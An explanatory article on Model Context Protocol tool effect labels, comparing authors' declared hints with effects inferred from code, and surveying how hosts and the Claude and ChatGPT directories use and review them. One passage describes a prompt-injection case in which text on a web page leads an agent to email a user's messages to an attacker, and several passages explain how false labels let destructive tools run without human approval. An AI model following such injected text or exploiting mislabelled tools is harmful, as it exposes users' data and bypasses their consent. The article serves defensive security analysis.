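# Checking tool authors' declared effect labels against automatically inferred effects

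## What an effect label claims and how it can be checked

An effect label is a short, machine-readable statement of what a software tool does besides returning an answer, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Programming languages and databases have long had such labels. Applications built around AI models now use them to decide whether a tool may run immediately or a person should approve the call first. The tool's author normally writes the label, which may be mistaken, out of date or deliberately false. Registries and researchers have therefore begun to compare labels with what automated analysis finds in the tools.

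### How an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are ordinary software for jobs such as looking up a forecast, editing a file or moving money. Many agents find and call their tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An author offers one or more tools through a program called a server, which may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The user works in a host, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. The host runs the model and forwards its calls. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also enforces consent.

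A call starts when the host requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and, if the author supplied them, the "annotations" where the Model Context Protocol specification puts effect labels. The host passes this material to the model. The model selects a tool by outputting its name and arguments, and the host either forwards the call or asks the user first. The server then runs the tool's code and returns a result. The model never sees the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this limitation the visibility gap.

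Servers are listed in catalogues called registries. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official one as a preview. It holds "self-reported information" from server maintainers and points to code stored elsewhere. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the entry for a weather server points to a package called weather-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning to such stores and to downstream marketplaces. In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", so a listing in the registry is no evidence that a tool's label is true.

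The host needs to know a tool's effects before the call because deleting a record or sending a message may be impossible to undo. The model can pick a destructive tool by mistake, or because an attacker planted an instruction in text the model read. One remedy is to ask the user for approval far more often. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of doing so in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They paired 25 open-source host applications with destructive tools sampled from the official registry and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. If every application asked about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask about more of the harmless tools that a rule-based filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, in 82.6% of those pairs instead of 32.5%. Correct labels on harmless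 tools would remove many of these questions, but false labels on destructive tools would again let them run without approval.

Labels also let a host state a rule once. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that a rule such as "confirm before any irreversible action" is the same for a calendar and a shop. The rule can therefore also apply to tools that nobody had in mind when writing it.

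### Declared, inferred and actual effects

An effect, in what follows, is any change or contact that a tool call causes beyond returning its answer. Writing a file is an effect, and so is sending data to another company. For any one tool there are three sets of effects to keep apart:

- **D**, the declared effects, which the author says the tool has;
- **E**, the inferred effects, which an automated analysis attributes to the tool from its code, its documentation or test runs;
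- **A**, the actual effects, which the tool can in fact have when it runs, on any input.

A label is honest when A ⊆ D, that is, when every effect the tool can have is among those declared. "Honest" describes the label, not the author's motives; Shi and colleagues note that mismatches also come from stale documentation and feature drift. Nobody can look A up, so a checker has only E and can test only whether E ⊆ D.

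In an example adapted from Shi and colleagues, a weather tool's author labels it read-only and describes it as returning the forecast for a city. This requires querying a forecast service, so D = {query the forecast service}. The code makes that query, but it also saves the city in a local history and reports it to an analytics service. A therefore has three members, two of which lie outside D, so the label is false. The author may have had harmless reasons, such as improving later recommendations, but a user who approved only a lookup did not agree to have it recorded.

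D here comes from the label and the description together. Without the description, a narrow reading of "read-only" rules out the saving but arguably not the reporting, which changes nothing on the user's machine. MCP covers outside contact with another of its four hints. A checker needs a rule for interpreting labels and descriptions before it can compare anything, and two checkers with different rules can reach opposite verdicts on the same code.

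### Two kinds of analysis error

An analysis can miss an effect the tool has or report one it doesn't have, and these two errors damage the test in different ways.

If an analysis never misses an effect, though it may report extra ones, then A ⊆ E. Passing the test then proves that the label includes every actual effect, because A ⊆ E ⊆ D. A failure is much weaker evidence against the label, because the undeclared effect may be one of the extras. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can work this way by assuming that the program might take any of its branches. If the weather tool's saving code runs only when a setting is on, and that setting can never be switched on, such an analysis will still report the save.

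If the analysis reports only real effects but may miss some, then E ⊆ A. When the check fails, some effect in E is missing from D. That effect is also in A, so A is not contained in D and the label is false. When the check passes, the label may still be false, because the analysis may have missed an undeclared effect. Test runs are the most common analysis of this kind. If a tester runs the weather tool in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and records it sending the city to the analytics service, the label is false. If the tester doesn't record this, the label may still be false, because the tool may send its reports only once a day.

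| Result of the test | Analysis misses nothing (A ⊆ E) | Analysis reports only real effects (E ⊆ A) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass: E ⊆ D | Label is honest | Open |
| Fail: E ⊄ D | Open | Label is false |

A registry therefore needs the first kind of analysis to vouch for labels and the second to reject false ones. Computer scientists use the terms soundness and completeness here, but which term fits which error depends on what the analysis is for. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a tool that wrongly reports some code as unreachable. The mistake is a false alarm in a style checker, but it breaks the program in a compiler that deletes unreachable code.

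No analysis can identify the effects of every program without missing any or reporting any that can't happen, because an effect may depend on whether the code before it ever finishes, and no program can decide that for all programs. Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. As Meyer stresses, an analysis can still be exact for particular programs, and the weather tool may well be one of them.

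In practice, analysers rarely meet even one of the two conditions strictly. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by programming-language researchers, every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of deliberately ignored some behaviour. A common choice is to treat eval, a JavaScript function that runs text as code, as doing nothing unless the analyser can work out the text in advance. Such an analyser would miss the analytics call in a weather tool that assembled the call as text and passed it to eval.

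When the analyser is a language model, rewording the question can be enough to shift its errors from missed mismatches to false reports. Shi and colleagues tested a model on 400 hand-labelled pairs of tool description and code. When they asked whether the description and code were consistent, about 96% of the mismatches it reported were real, but it missed more than half of those that existed. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it missed none, but about a fifth of its reports were false. With either wording, the model's answer doesn't prove that a description matches its code or that it doesn't.

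Meyer argues that a missed violation does more damage in principle, but that false alarms make an analyser useless in practice because people stop reading its output. Both errors matter a little less for label checking, since only errors about effects outside D can change the verdict. If an analysis overlooks the weather tool's query to the forecast service, the verdict stays the same because the author declared that query. If it finds the save but misses the analytics report, it still reaches the right verdict on the label, but its list of reasons is incomplete.

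### Four outcomes of a comparison

*Agreement* means that D and E match. The weather tool would be in agreement if its author rewrote the label to declare the saving and the reporting, and an analysis found exactly those two effects and the forecast query. How strongly agreement supports the label depends on which column of the table the analysis belongs in.

*Under-declaration* means that a tool has an effect its author did not declare, as the weather tool currently does. This is the dangerous outcome for a host that skips the approval prompt when a tool is labeled read-only.

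*Over-declaration* means declaring an effect the tool does not have. The subset test never catches this, so an author who declares every possible effect will always pass, with a label that is honest by the definition above but nearly useless. Users bear the consequences. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which proposes detailed "effect contracts" for tools, points out that listing effects a tool cannot produce may block permitted work, whereas omitting effects may let unauthorised behaviour through. Proving over-declaration also requires the opposite kind of evidence from proving under-declaration. Showing that a tool never deletes anything requires an analysis that misses nothing, because test runs without a deletion cannot prove it, however many there are.

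A missing label works much like an over-declaration in MCP, because the protocol's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive and in contact with the outside world, so neither effect can be under-declared. Missing labels are also common. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry and found that 26.0% had no annotations.

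A tool can be over- and under-declared at once. The weather tool would be both if its author had declared that it deletes files and had still not mentioned the analytics service.

The remaining outcome is *unresolved*, and an accurate checker should report it often. The analysis may have stopped before the end of the code; the checker that Shi and colleagues built follows function calls only three levels deep, so it can miss an effect at the fourth level. There may also be no code to examine. Of the 18,688 distinct servers in the registry snapshot that Trofimov and Novikov took in July 2026, 9,234 offered a remote address, and even when a remote server's source code is published, an outsider cannot easily confirm that the published version is the one running. Recording such cases as agreement would treat a failure to find an effect as proof that none exists. Trofimov and Novikov argue for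 separating a tool's established, assumed and unknown properties, and Zhou and Zhang want uncertain effects marked as such. A verdict can also become outdated, because a tool may start forwarding data to a new recipient without any change to its name or inputs.

### Four ways to treat a label

A host can *trust* the label and act on D. Yao and colleagues found in VS Code's source code that it skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, also uses the labels to decide whether to ask. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it does not define how a server becomes trusted. According to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

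*Auditing* a label means keeping D, computing E separately and comparing the two. A disagreement is a reason to reject the tool, question the author or investigate further. An author can also supply a proof with the label, which leaves the checker the easier task of verifying the proof.

A host or registry can instead replace the label, discarding D and acting on E alone. Qwen Code, another coding agent, comes close to this by using a language-model classifier to decide about tool calls where the program it descends from would have prompted the user. Replacing the label removes the author's opportunity to lie, but it also discards what the author knows. Program analysis identifies possible operations and execution records show what occurred, as Zhou and Zhang observe, but a developer's description can cover behaviour inside an external service that neither of them reaches. A host that acts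 on E alone will not ask the user about a deletion that the author declared but the analysis missed, whereas a host that acts on both D and E will.

The last option is to *enforce* the label by blocking, at run time, any effect outside D. This guarantees A ⊆ D for the effects the mechanism can block, without requiring E. The MCP blog post recommends doing this with network controls or sandboxing when someone needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. A sandbox around the weather tool would allow the connection to the forecast service and block both the write to the history and the connection to the analytics service. Enforcement would not correct a label that declares too much, because it permits everything in D. A host also cannot sandbox a server that runs on someone else's computer, and a sandbox cannot control where the forecast service sends the city after receiving it.

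## Model Context Protocol hints: what authors declare and what hosts do with it

MCP lets a tool's author set four optional true-or-false effect labels, called hints. The meanings and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a Python version of the protocol's schema. The last column gives example uses from Model Context Protocol's March 2026 blog post.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a host can do with it |
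|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes (false: it only adds things) | true | Show a warning before the call if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Treat the output as possibly hostile if true |

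In the schema, destructiveHint and idempotentHint are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. The same structure has a fifth field, title, for a display name.

The weather tool saves every queried city in a local history, so readOnlyHint should be false. The save only adds an entry, so destructiveHint can be false too, and idempotentHint depends on whether a second query about the same city adds a second entry. openWorldHint should be true because the tool contacts a forecast service. It would also be true if the tool reported to an analytics company, so the author could set all four hints correctly without disclosing the analytics call. A checker would therefore have to read the tool's description as well as its hints.

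None of the definitions makes clear whether a tool's "environment" includes a log on the tool author's own server. "External" is also ambiguous because, as the blog post notes, it might mean outside a company's network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

Each hint also has to cover every possible call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page, includes a sample tool called execute_sql, which runs whatever database query the model writes. A query may read a row or drop a table, so the only accurate label is "destructive". A host that acts on this label will ask the user about harmless queries too, unless the author splits the tool into one for reading and one for writing.

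The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so setting destructiveHint to true adds no information for a host that follows them. Only values that declare a tool safer than the default can relax the host's behaviour, so the blog post recommends that authors mark read-only tools as read-only, additive ones as non-destructive and closed-domain ones as closed. A dishonest author would choose the same values, so an audit for under-declaration can concentrate on them.

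### Why the protocol calls them hints

Annotations entered the specification in its revision of 26 March 2025. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal, according to an unofficial MCP blog (2026). During the review Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, raised an objection that the official post of Model Context Protocol quotes. He thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (A client, in MCP's documents, is the part of the host that talks to a server.)

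Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

The final design was a compromise. Every field is a hint that hosts should distrust by default, and each host decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. A comment in the schema still takes a position close to Hosmer's, advising clients never to make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. The specification's binding rule is vaguer, because it requires hosts to distrust such annotations without saying what they may still do with them.

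In response to Spahr-Summers, the blog post says that a company running its own servers behind a login can base policy on their hints, whereas hints from a stranger's server are "informational at best". The post also describes policy engines that combine hints with other signals, so no single hint has to be fully reliable. An independent audit of the label could be one such signal. It would also bear on the condition in Spahr-Summers's remark, because it could give a host some reason to believe a label without knowing its author.

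### New proposals and the July 2026 revision

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and by March 2026 five open SEPs concerned annotations or something closely related. Three were named after single fields: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. Another, on "comprehensive" annotations, dealt with governance and user interfaces. The fifth, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while using MCP in production. Judging by the code for it in a pull request by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, servers would declare whether a tool handles health, personal or financial data or credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call can be. If the destinations were specific enough, the weather tool's author could list the analytics service among them.

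Part of the demand for more labels comes from dangers that arise when tools are combined. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of reading private data, taking in untrusted content and sending messages out the "lethal trifecta". A tool that searches e-mail may be harmless alone. If the same session includes a web reader and a tool for sending messages, an attacker's text on a web page can lead the model to send the user's e-mails to the attacker. A host could watch for this combination if it knew which tools had each ability, but none of the four hints marks a tool that reads private data.

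More labels would also give authors more to get wrong. The blog post suggests several questions for judging a new annotation, including what a host would do differently because of it and whether it is a hint or a contract. The post argues that an annotation whose value depends on its being true is a contract and belongs in a layer that can enforce it. readOnlyHint would have trouble passing this test today, because its main use is to let a host skip a prompt, which according to the post makes sense only if the host trusts the hint.

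A Tool Annotations Interest Group now discusses these proposals. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, the group can make recommendations but not change the specification. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change from one call to the next, which would help with tools like execute_sql. The agenda and open questions were the same in the online charter on 26 November 2026, and on 28 November Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final.

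The specification's major revision of 28 July 2026 did not change the hints, which are still optional. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) contains nothing about the four fields, and the rule on untrusted servers has the same wording as in the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025).

Some of the other changes do affect anyone who checks labels. A server may no longer offer different tools on different connections, though it may still vary them with the caller's credentials. If the server follows this rule, an auditor with the same access as a user should see the same tools. Servers must also state how long a host may reuse a stored copy of the tool list (five minutes in the specification's sample reply). The hints are part of that list, so a host may keep using an old label after the author has corrected it.

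The revision also changed how a server asks the user a question during a call. The server now replies that it needs input, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. Unlike a fixed label, such a question can be about the actual query, but it still depends on the server's author to write the check in good faith.

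### How much authors declare

For their census, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels as servers send them. They asked all 9,234 remote servers in their July 2026 snapshot for a list of tools, without calling any tool, and 4,838 returned at least one. One publisher, io.github.pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of those servers. It accounted for 44,227 of the 98,291 tools, or 45%, and set all four hints on every one. Excluding this publisher changes most of the figures substantially.

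| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint set on a read-only tool, where it has no meaning | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| destructiveHint set where it does have a meaning | 12.9% | 11.7% |
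| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column better shows what authors in general do, because the left-hand column largely reflects one publisher's template. Trofimov and Novikov also warn that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. The last two rows are nearly the same in both columns. About one tool in eight has a meaningful destructiveHint, and most of these hints are reassuring, since 9.8% of all tools declare that they make only additive changes and 3.1% declare destructive ones.

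Labels are scarcer still among servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 such servers at random from 7,258 on npm and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers tested the same way, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies that begin with popular servers will probably overstate how much authors declare.

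Afsar also found that authors label either all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Authors who label their tools often vary the values from tool to tool. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 76.7% of the remote servers that had several tools and set at least one hint used more than one combination of values.

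Both counts cover only what servers declare. Trofimov and Novikov point out that comparing the declarations with behaviour would require analysing the implementations, and neither study includes such an analysis.

### Which hosts act on the hints

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues studied 41 open-source hosts, favouring the projects with the most GitHub stars in each category. Of these, 25 are applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP call under default settings. A second agent from a different vendor repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same outcome each time.

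Of the 41 hosts, 32 do not prompt the user before a tool call. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, though one of them, VS Code, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. Qwen Code uses its classifier to decide whether to prompt. Codex CLI prompts unless the author has marked the tool as non-destructive and as either read-only or closed-world.

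The default prompt therefore depends on a hint in only two of the hosts. destructiveHint has even less influence. Yao and colleagues found that it changed nothing in the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, because those that prompt the user would do so without it and the rest ignore it. To check their reading of the code, they connected several hosts to a test server with an annotated tool that deleted notes and had no confirmation step of its own. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking for confirmation. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog first.

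Closed products seem to require approval more often. When Yao and colleagues added seven of them, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of application pairs in which a destructive tool runs without enforced approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. For these seven, they had to rely on documentation instead of source code.

Hosts make little use of the hints in other ways. According to the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, no host let users filter tools by hint or displayed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. The post attributes this partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations disruptive and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want additional annotations.

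Most of the hosts in the study don't ask for confirmation before destructive tool calls, but some server authors assume that they do. For example, a server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions.

### Finding the destructive tools

For the server side, Yao and colleagues started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry. They kept the 17,554 that were public, active, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 of these with the most stars and a random 800 of the rest, and read the code without running it.

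A rule-based extractor then searched the 1,000 repositories. It found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. A tool got a flag for any of four reasons:

- its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send" and did not begin with one such as "get" or "list";
- its author had set destructiveHint to true, without also marking the tool read-only;
- its description warned that the action was permanent;
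- its code called a confirmation routine.

The researchers excluded 100 flagged tools they had used to develop the extractor and sampled 366 of the rest. Two language models from different companies read each tool's code and judged whether some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They agreed on 89% of the tools, and a third model decided the rest, which gave 269 destructive tools.

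Two people checked a sample of 60 without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labeled an action destructive, but the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools.

The extractor did much worse. In 40 of the repositories, drawn at random, the models listed every tool they could find. Of these 1,519 tools, 319 were destructive, and the extractor had missed 265 of those (83%). It had not detected 131 of the missed tools at all, often because the code registered them through a framework's wrapper or generated them from a table. It had detected the other 134 but not flagged them as suspicious.

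The extractor was good enough for collecting examples, especially since the researchers measured what it missed. It would work badly as an audit because it both misses effects and reports false ones, so neither a pass nor a failure would prove anything about a label. One of its four criteria is the author's own destructiveHint, so it partly copies the declaration it would be checking. It would overlook a deleting tool with an innocuous name, a bland description and no annotation.

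About a fifth of the tools in the 40 repositories were destructive, but only 3.1% of those in Trofimov and Novikov's census are declared destructive. The gap shows how much depends on the protocol's default, which treats a tool without hints as destructive. Because of that default, and because the two samples differ, the gap is not a rate of false labels. After adding the tools the extractor had missed, Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive annotation. Another 20% have the annotation but no confirmation step, so any protection depends on the host. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 43 to 88% and 6 to 44%.

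### What would change if hosts followed the defaults

Yao and colleagues combined the two halves of their study to estimate that 60.7% of tool-application pairs have no enforced approval. They weighted the 269 destructive tools to represent the registry and worked out from the code whether anything would make the call wait for a person's approval in each pair.

If every host prompted for each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%, both for the applications and for all 41 hosts, which start from 74.9%. The two groups would reach the same figure because only the label would determine whether a host prompts. Authors wouldn't need to add labels, because most of the destructive tools carry neither of these two, and a host that followed the protocol's defaults would already prompt for them.

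Relying on servers to request confirmation would achieve much less. If every host showed users the servers' confirmation questions, the share for applications would fall only to 56.7%, because few destructive tools include any. The July 2026 revision makes these questions easier to send, but tool authors would still have to write them.

The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which the tool is destructive, its author has labelled it safe, and the server has no confirmation step of its own. A host that relies on the label would not prompt the user about these tools, so an audit of labels would have to catch them. A stricter host could catch some of them without an audit by skipping the prompt only for tools marked read-only and ignoring destructiveHint when it is false, but it would also prompt the user about more harmless tools.

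Some of these labels may not be mistakes. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but the schema contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a sent message arguably only adds something, so an author could set destructiveHint to false on such a tool in good faith. An auditor has to settle such cases before counting violations, and the Claude and ChatGPT directories each have their own definitions.

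The true remainder is probably larger, because the 5.4% covers only tools that the extractor flagged. Including the tools it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Yao and colleagues had no annotation data for the missed tools, so they assumed that these had no hints and that hosts would prompt the user about them. Any missed tools that carry a reassuring label would raise the figure further.

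The drawback is more prompts about harmless tools. Across all 41 hosts, the user would be prompted in 82.4% of the pairs with a wrongly flagged tool, up from 19.9% and close to the rate for the applications alone. This figure excludes the harmless tools that the extractor did not flag. The rule also applies to those tools when they have no hints, and on 122 of the 194 servers in Afsar's random sample, it would trigger a prompt for every tool.

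## The Claude and ChatGPT directories: reviewing labels from outside the server

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of MCP servers for their own products, and both can reject a server whose hints are missing or wrong. For a remote server, the author submits a web address but not the source code, so reviewers see only each tool's definition (its name, description, input schema and hints) and the results of any calls they make.

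### Submitting a server to Anthropic

Anthropic calls a listed server a connector. The author enters the server's address in a developer portal, which fetches the tools and sorts them into read-only and write tools based on their hints. The portal flags any tool that lacks a title or annotation, according to Anthropic's submission guide. The author also states whether the connector reads data, writes data or both, and confirms that they have run every tool.

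In a checklist for authors, Anthropic requires readOnlyHint to be true on tools that only read and destructiveHint to be true on tools that "modify or delete data". Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user about each call and can require confirmation for a destructive one, depending on the user's and organisation's settings.

The portal flags missing hints, which are much easier to detect than false ones. In an FAQ that was online in April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing hints but gave no figure for false ones. Anthropic covers accuracy in its directory policy, which requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality". The weather tool would break this rule even if all its hints were correct, because its description doesn't mention the analytics call.

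After an author submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it as "Community". Anthropic's guidance for authors doesn't explain what the scan examines, so an outsider can't tell whether the scan compares the hints with anything besides the tool's description.

Some connectors go on to a slower review for the label "Verified", in which reviewers test how each tool functions. Authors cannot apply for this review. An automatic process selects connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users, so the most closely reviewed connectors are not necessarily the dangerous ones. An obscure connector with a deletion tool marked read-only might never reach a human reviewer, although its tools run the same way whether it is labeled "Community" or "Verified". Before users connect to a Community connector, Claude reminds them that nobody has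 reviewed it in depth.

Anthropic states that even for Verified connectors, the review "isn't a security audit" and the developer can change the tools afterwards. The functional test covers quality and compatibility. Under the checklist, every tool must return a successful response to valid input, which shows that the tool does what its author promised. For an effect label to be correct, the tool must also do nothing else. The weather tool passes the test if it returns a forecast, whether or not the server also reports the city to an analytics company.

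A reviewer could still catch some false labels this way, for example if a record disappeared from the test account after a call to a "read-only" tool. But much of what a remote server does isn't visible in the account or the response.

### Why Anthropic makes authors split tools

Programs on the web usually communicate through HTTP, in which every request has a method. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are "safe" methods, meant for retrieving information. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are "unsafe" because they can create, change or remove something. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe and unsafe methods, such as a single api_request tool that covers an entire service and lets the model choose the method.

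The author has to split such a tool into one that reads and one or more that write, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Explaining in the description which operations are safe doesn't satisfy the rule.

Splitting the tool makes the label informative because a hint has to cover every call. Suppose that reading has the effects R and writing has the effects W. The combined tool has the actual effects A = R ∪ W, so an accurate label must declare W, and observing a write doesn't show whether the reading part is safe. After the split, the reading tool's label means that R contains no modification, so a single modification during a read would prove the label false. Someone with access to the code or network traffic can also run a simpler test by checking whether the reading tool ever sends an unsafe request.

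HTTP methods are an imperfect guide to effects, however. A badly designed service may delete a record in response to a GET request, while many services accept complicated searches through POST. An audit based on methods alone would miss the deletion and wrongly flag the search. The rule is also little help with a tool like execute_sql, which can send a harmless query and a destructive one by the same method. For tools that accept free-form paths or queries, Anthropic requires the description to name the target service's interface or link to its documentation. A reviewer then at least knows where to look up what a request can do.

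Under the corresponding rule in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which does not depend on HTTP, authors must expose each operation as a separate tool with its own annotations. They may not use a generic "executor" to reach operations they have not submitted for review.

### Submitting a server to OpenAI

OpenAI's directory lists plugins for both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A plugin can contain a connection to an MCP server, instructions for the model (called skills), or both. The author uploads the plugin under a verified identity, proves control of the server's domain by placing a token there, and connects the server. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, an automated scan then collects the tool definitions and reports any issues. Setup errors block submission, but the author can send other findings to the review team.

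OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for three of the four hints, so MCP's defaults never apply to them. OpenAI's guidelines define the values as follows.

| Hint | Set to true | Set to false |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Retrieval, computation or previews that modify nothing | Changing outside state, saving artefacts, starting stateful jobs, sending messages, uploading files |
| destructiveHint | Writes that may be destructive or irreversible, such as deleting, overwriting, cancelling or revoking access | Read-only tools, and writes that only add something |
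| openWorldHint | Contact with public or open-ended parties, including web searches | Permitted for tools confined to a bounded private account, workspace or catalogue |

These definitions settle some questions that the protocol leaves open. Sending a message that can't be unsent counts as destructive, even though it only adds something. But the weather tool's openWorldHint becomes harder to set, because the tool contacts a single outside service and OpenAI says "connectivity alone" does not determine the value. As in MCP itself, no hint covers the analytics call, but the guidelines separately forbid hidden side effects and undisclosed tracking.

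The review team tests the plugin with material from the author, including a test account, a video, five positive test cases and three negative ones. A positive case gives a prompt, the tools it should trigger and the expected result. A negative case gives a request that the plugin should not carry out. For an imaginary plugin that searches and reads notes, one of OpenAI's sample negative cases is "Delete all my notes." A refusal shows that the plugin does not delete notes on request, but a search tool that secretly deleted a note with each search could pass the same test. Because the author chooses the cases, they are unlikely to trigger an effect that the author wants to hide.

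OpenAI has also published a way to compare hints with source code, but the developer runs it. *ChatGPT App Submission* (2026) is a skill that directs a coding agent to read each tool's implementation, follow the helper functions it calls, and compare the hints with what the code does, without relying on the tool's name. If a hint looks wrong, the agent asks the developer for permission to correct it. The agent then writes a file for the submission form, in the format defined in OpenAI's *ChatGPT App Submission Import*.

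This can catch honest mistakes before OpenAI sees the plugin. A dishonest developer can skip the comparison or edit the file, and OpenAI does not receive the code it would need to repeat the comparison.

### When OpenAI stopped requiring justifications

OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about whether authors must also justify each hint in writing. Under the guidelines as of 7 November 2026, justifications are "no longer required", but OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still described them on 23 November.

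The guidelines are current on this point. By May 2026, OpenAI had announced in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* that the submission form would require the justifications. On 19 August, its *Plugin submission errors* listed a missing justification among the errors that block a submission, and on 31 August the full documentation in its *Plugins* still required a detailed justification for each hint. OpenAI therefore dropped the requirement between 31 August and 7 November. The newer instructions for uploading a plugin contain no request for justifications, so the review page is evidently out of date. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* does not record the change.

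A justification was never strong evidence, because an author who lied about a hint could also lie in the explanation. OpenAI also warned that describing a tool as "functionally read-only" would not override a contrary hint. But the explanation gave reviewers specific claims to test, such as that the user must confirm each deletion. Authors can now submit a clarification when they appeal after the automated review flags an annotation. Reviewers will therefore tend to get explanations for flagged labels but not for false labels that pass the automated review.

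### What OpenAI can check after publication

In August 2026, an author who wanted to change a published tool definition had to submit a new version for review, according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*. OpenAI now scans published servers daily and compares their current tool definitions with the published ones. It removes deleted tools from the directory as soon as a scan detects the deletion, and it withholds new tools until they pass automated checks. For a changed tool, the old definition stays live until the new one passes. OpenAI does not approve an update if the check is incomplete, even if the check has found no problem. If the author appeals a finding, automatic updates pause and the review team considers the held changes.

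The review page also warns authors that "OpenAI retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation." The daily comparison is therefore between two versions of D, the declared effects. If the weather tool's author adds the analytics call after publication without changing the definition, the two versions are identical and the comparison flags nothing. OpenAI lets authors deploy such server-only changes without a new scan as long as the changes preserve the published "contract", and the author initially decides whether they do.

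Keeping only the definition can also delay an honest correction. Suppose an author changes a read-only tool so that it deletes old entries, and updates the hints at the same time. The new code runs immediately, but ChatGPT keeps using the old hints until a scan finds the new ones and they pass the automated checks. If the checks hold the update, the tool can stay labelled read-only even longer. OpenAI tells authors to keep the server compatible with the live definition in the meantime. It is safer to get the more cautious label approved before deploying the code.

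The missing code also makes later disputes harder to investigate. If a user complains that a tool deleted something last week, OpenAI can look up last week's label, but it has no copy of last week's program to compare with the label. It can examine the server as it runs now, but the author may have changed it since.

Anthropic is in much the same position with remote servers. Under its maintenance rules, authors add, change or remove tools by deploying the change, without resubmitting anything. In July, *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". That sentence was gone by December, and the directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" without saying what the ongoing reviews involve.

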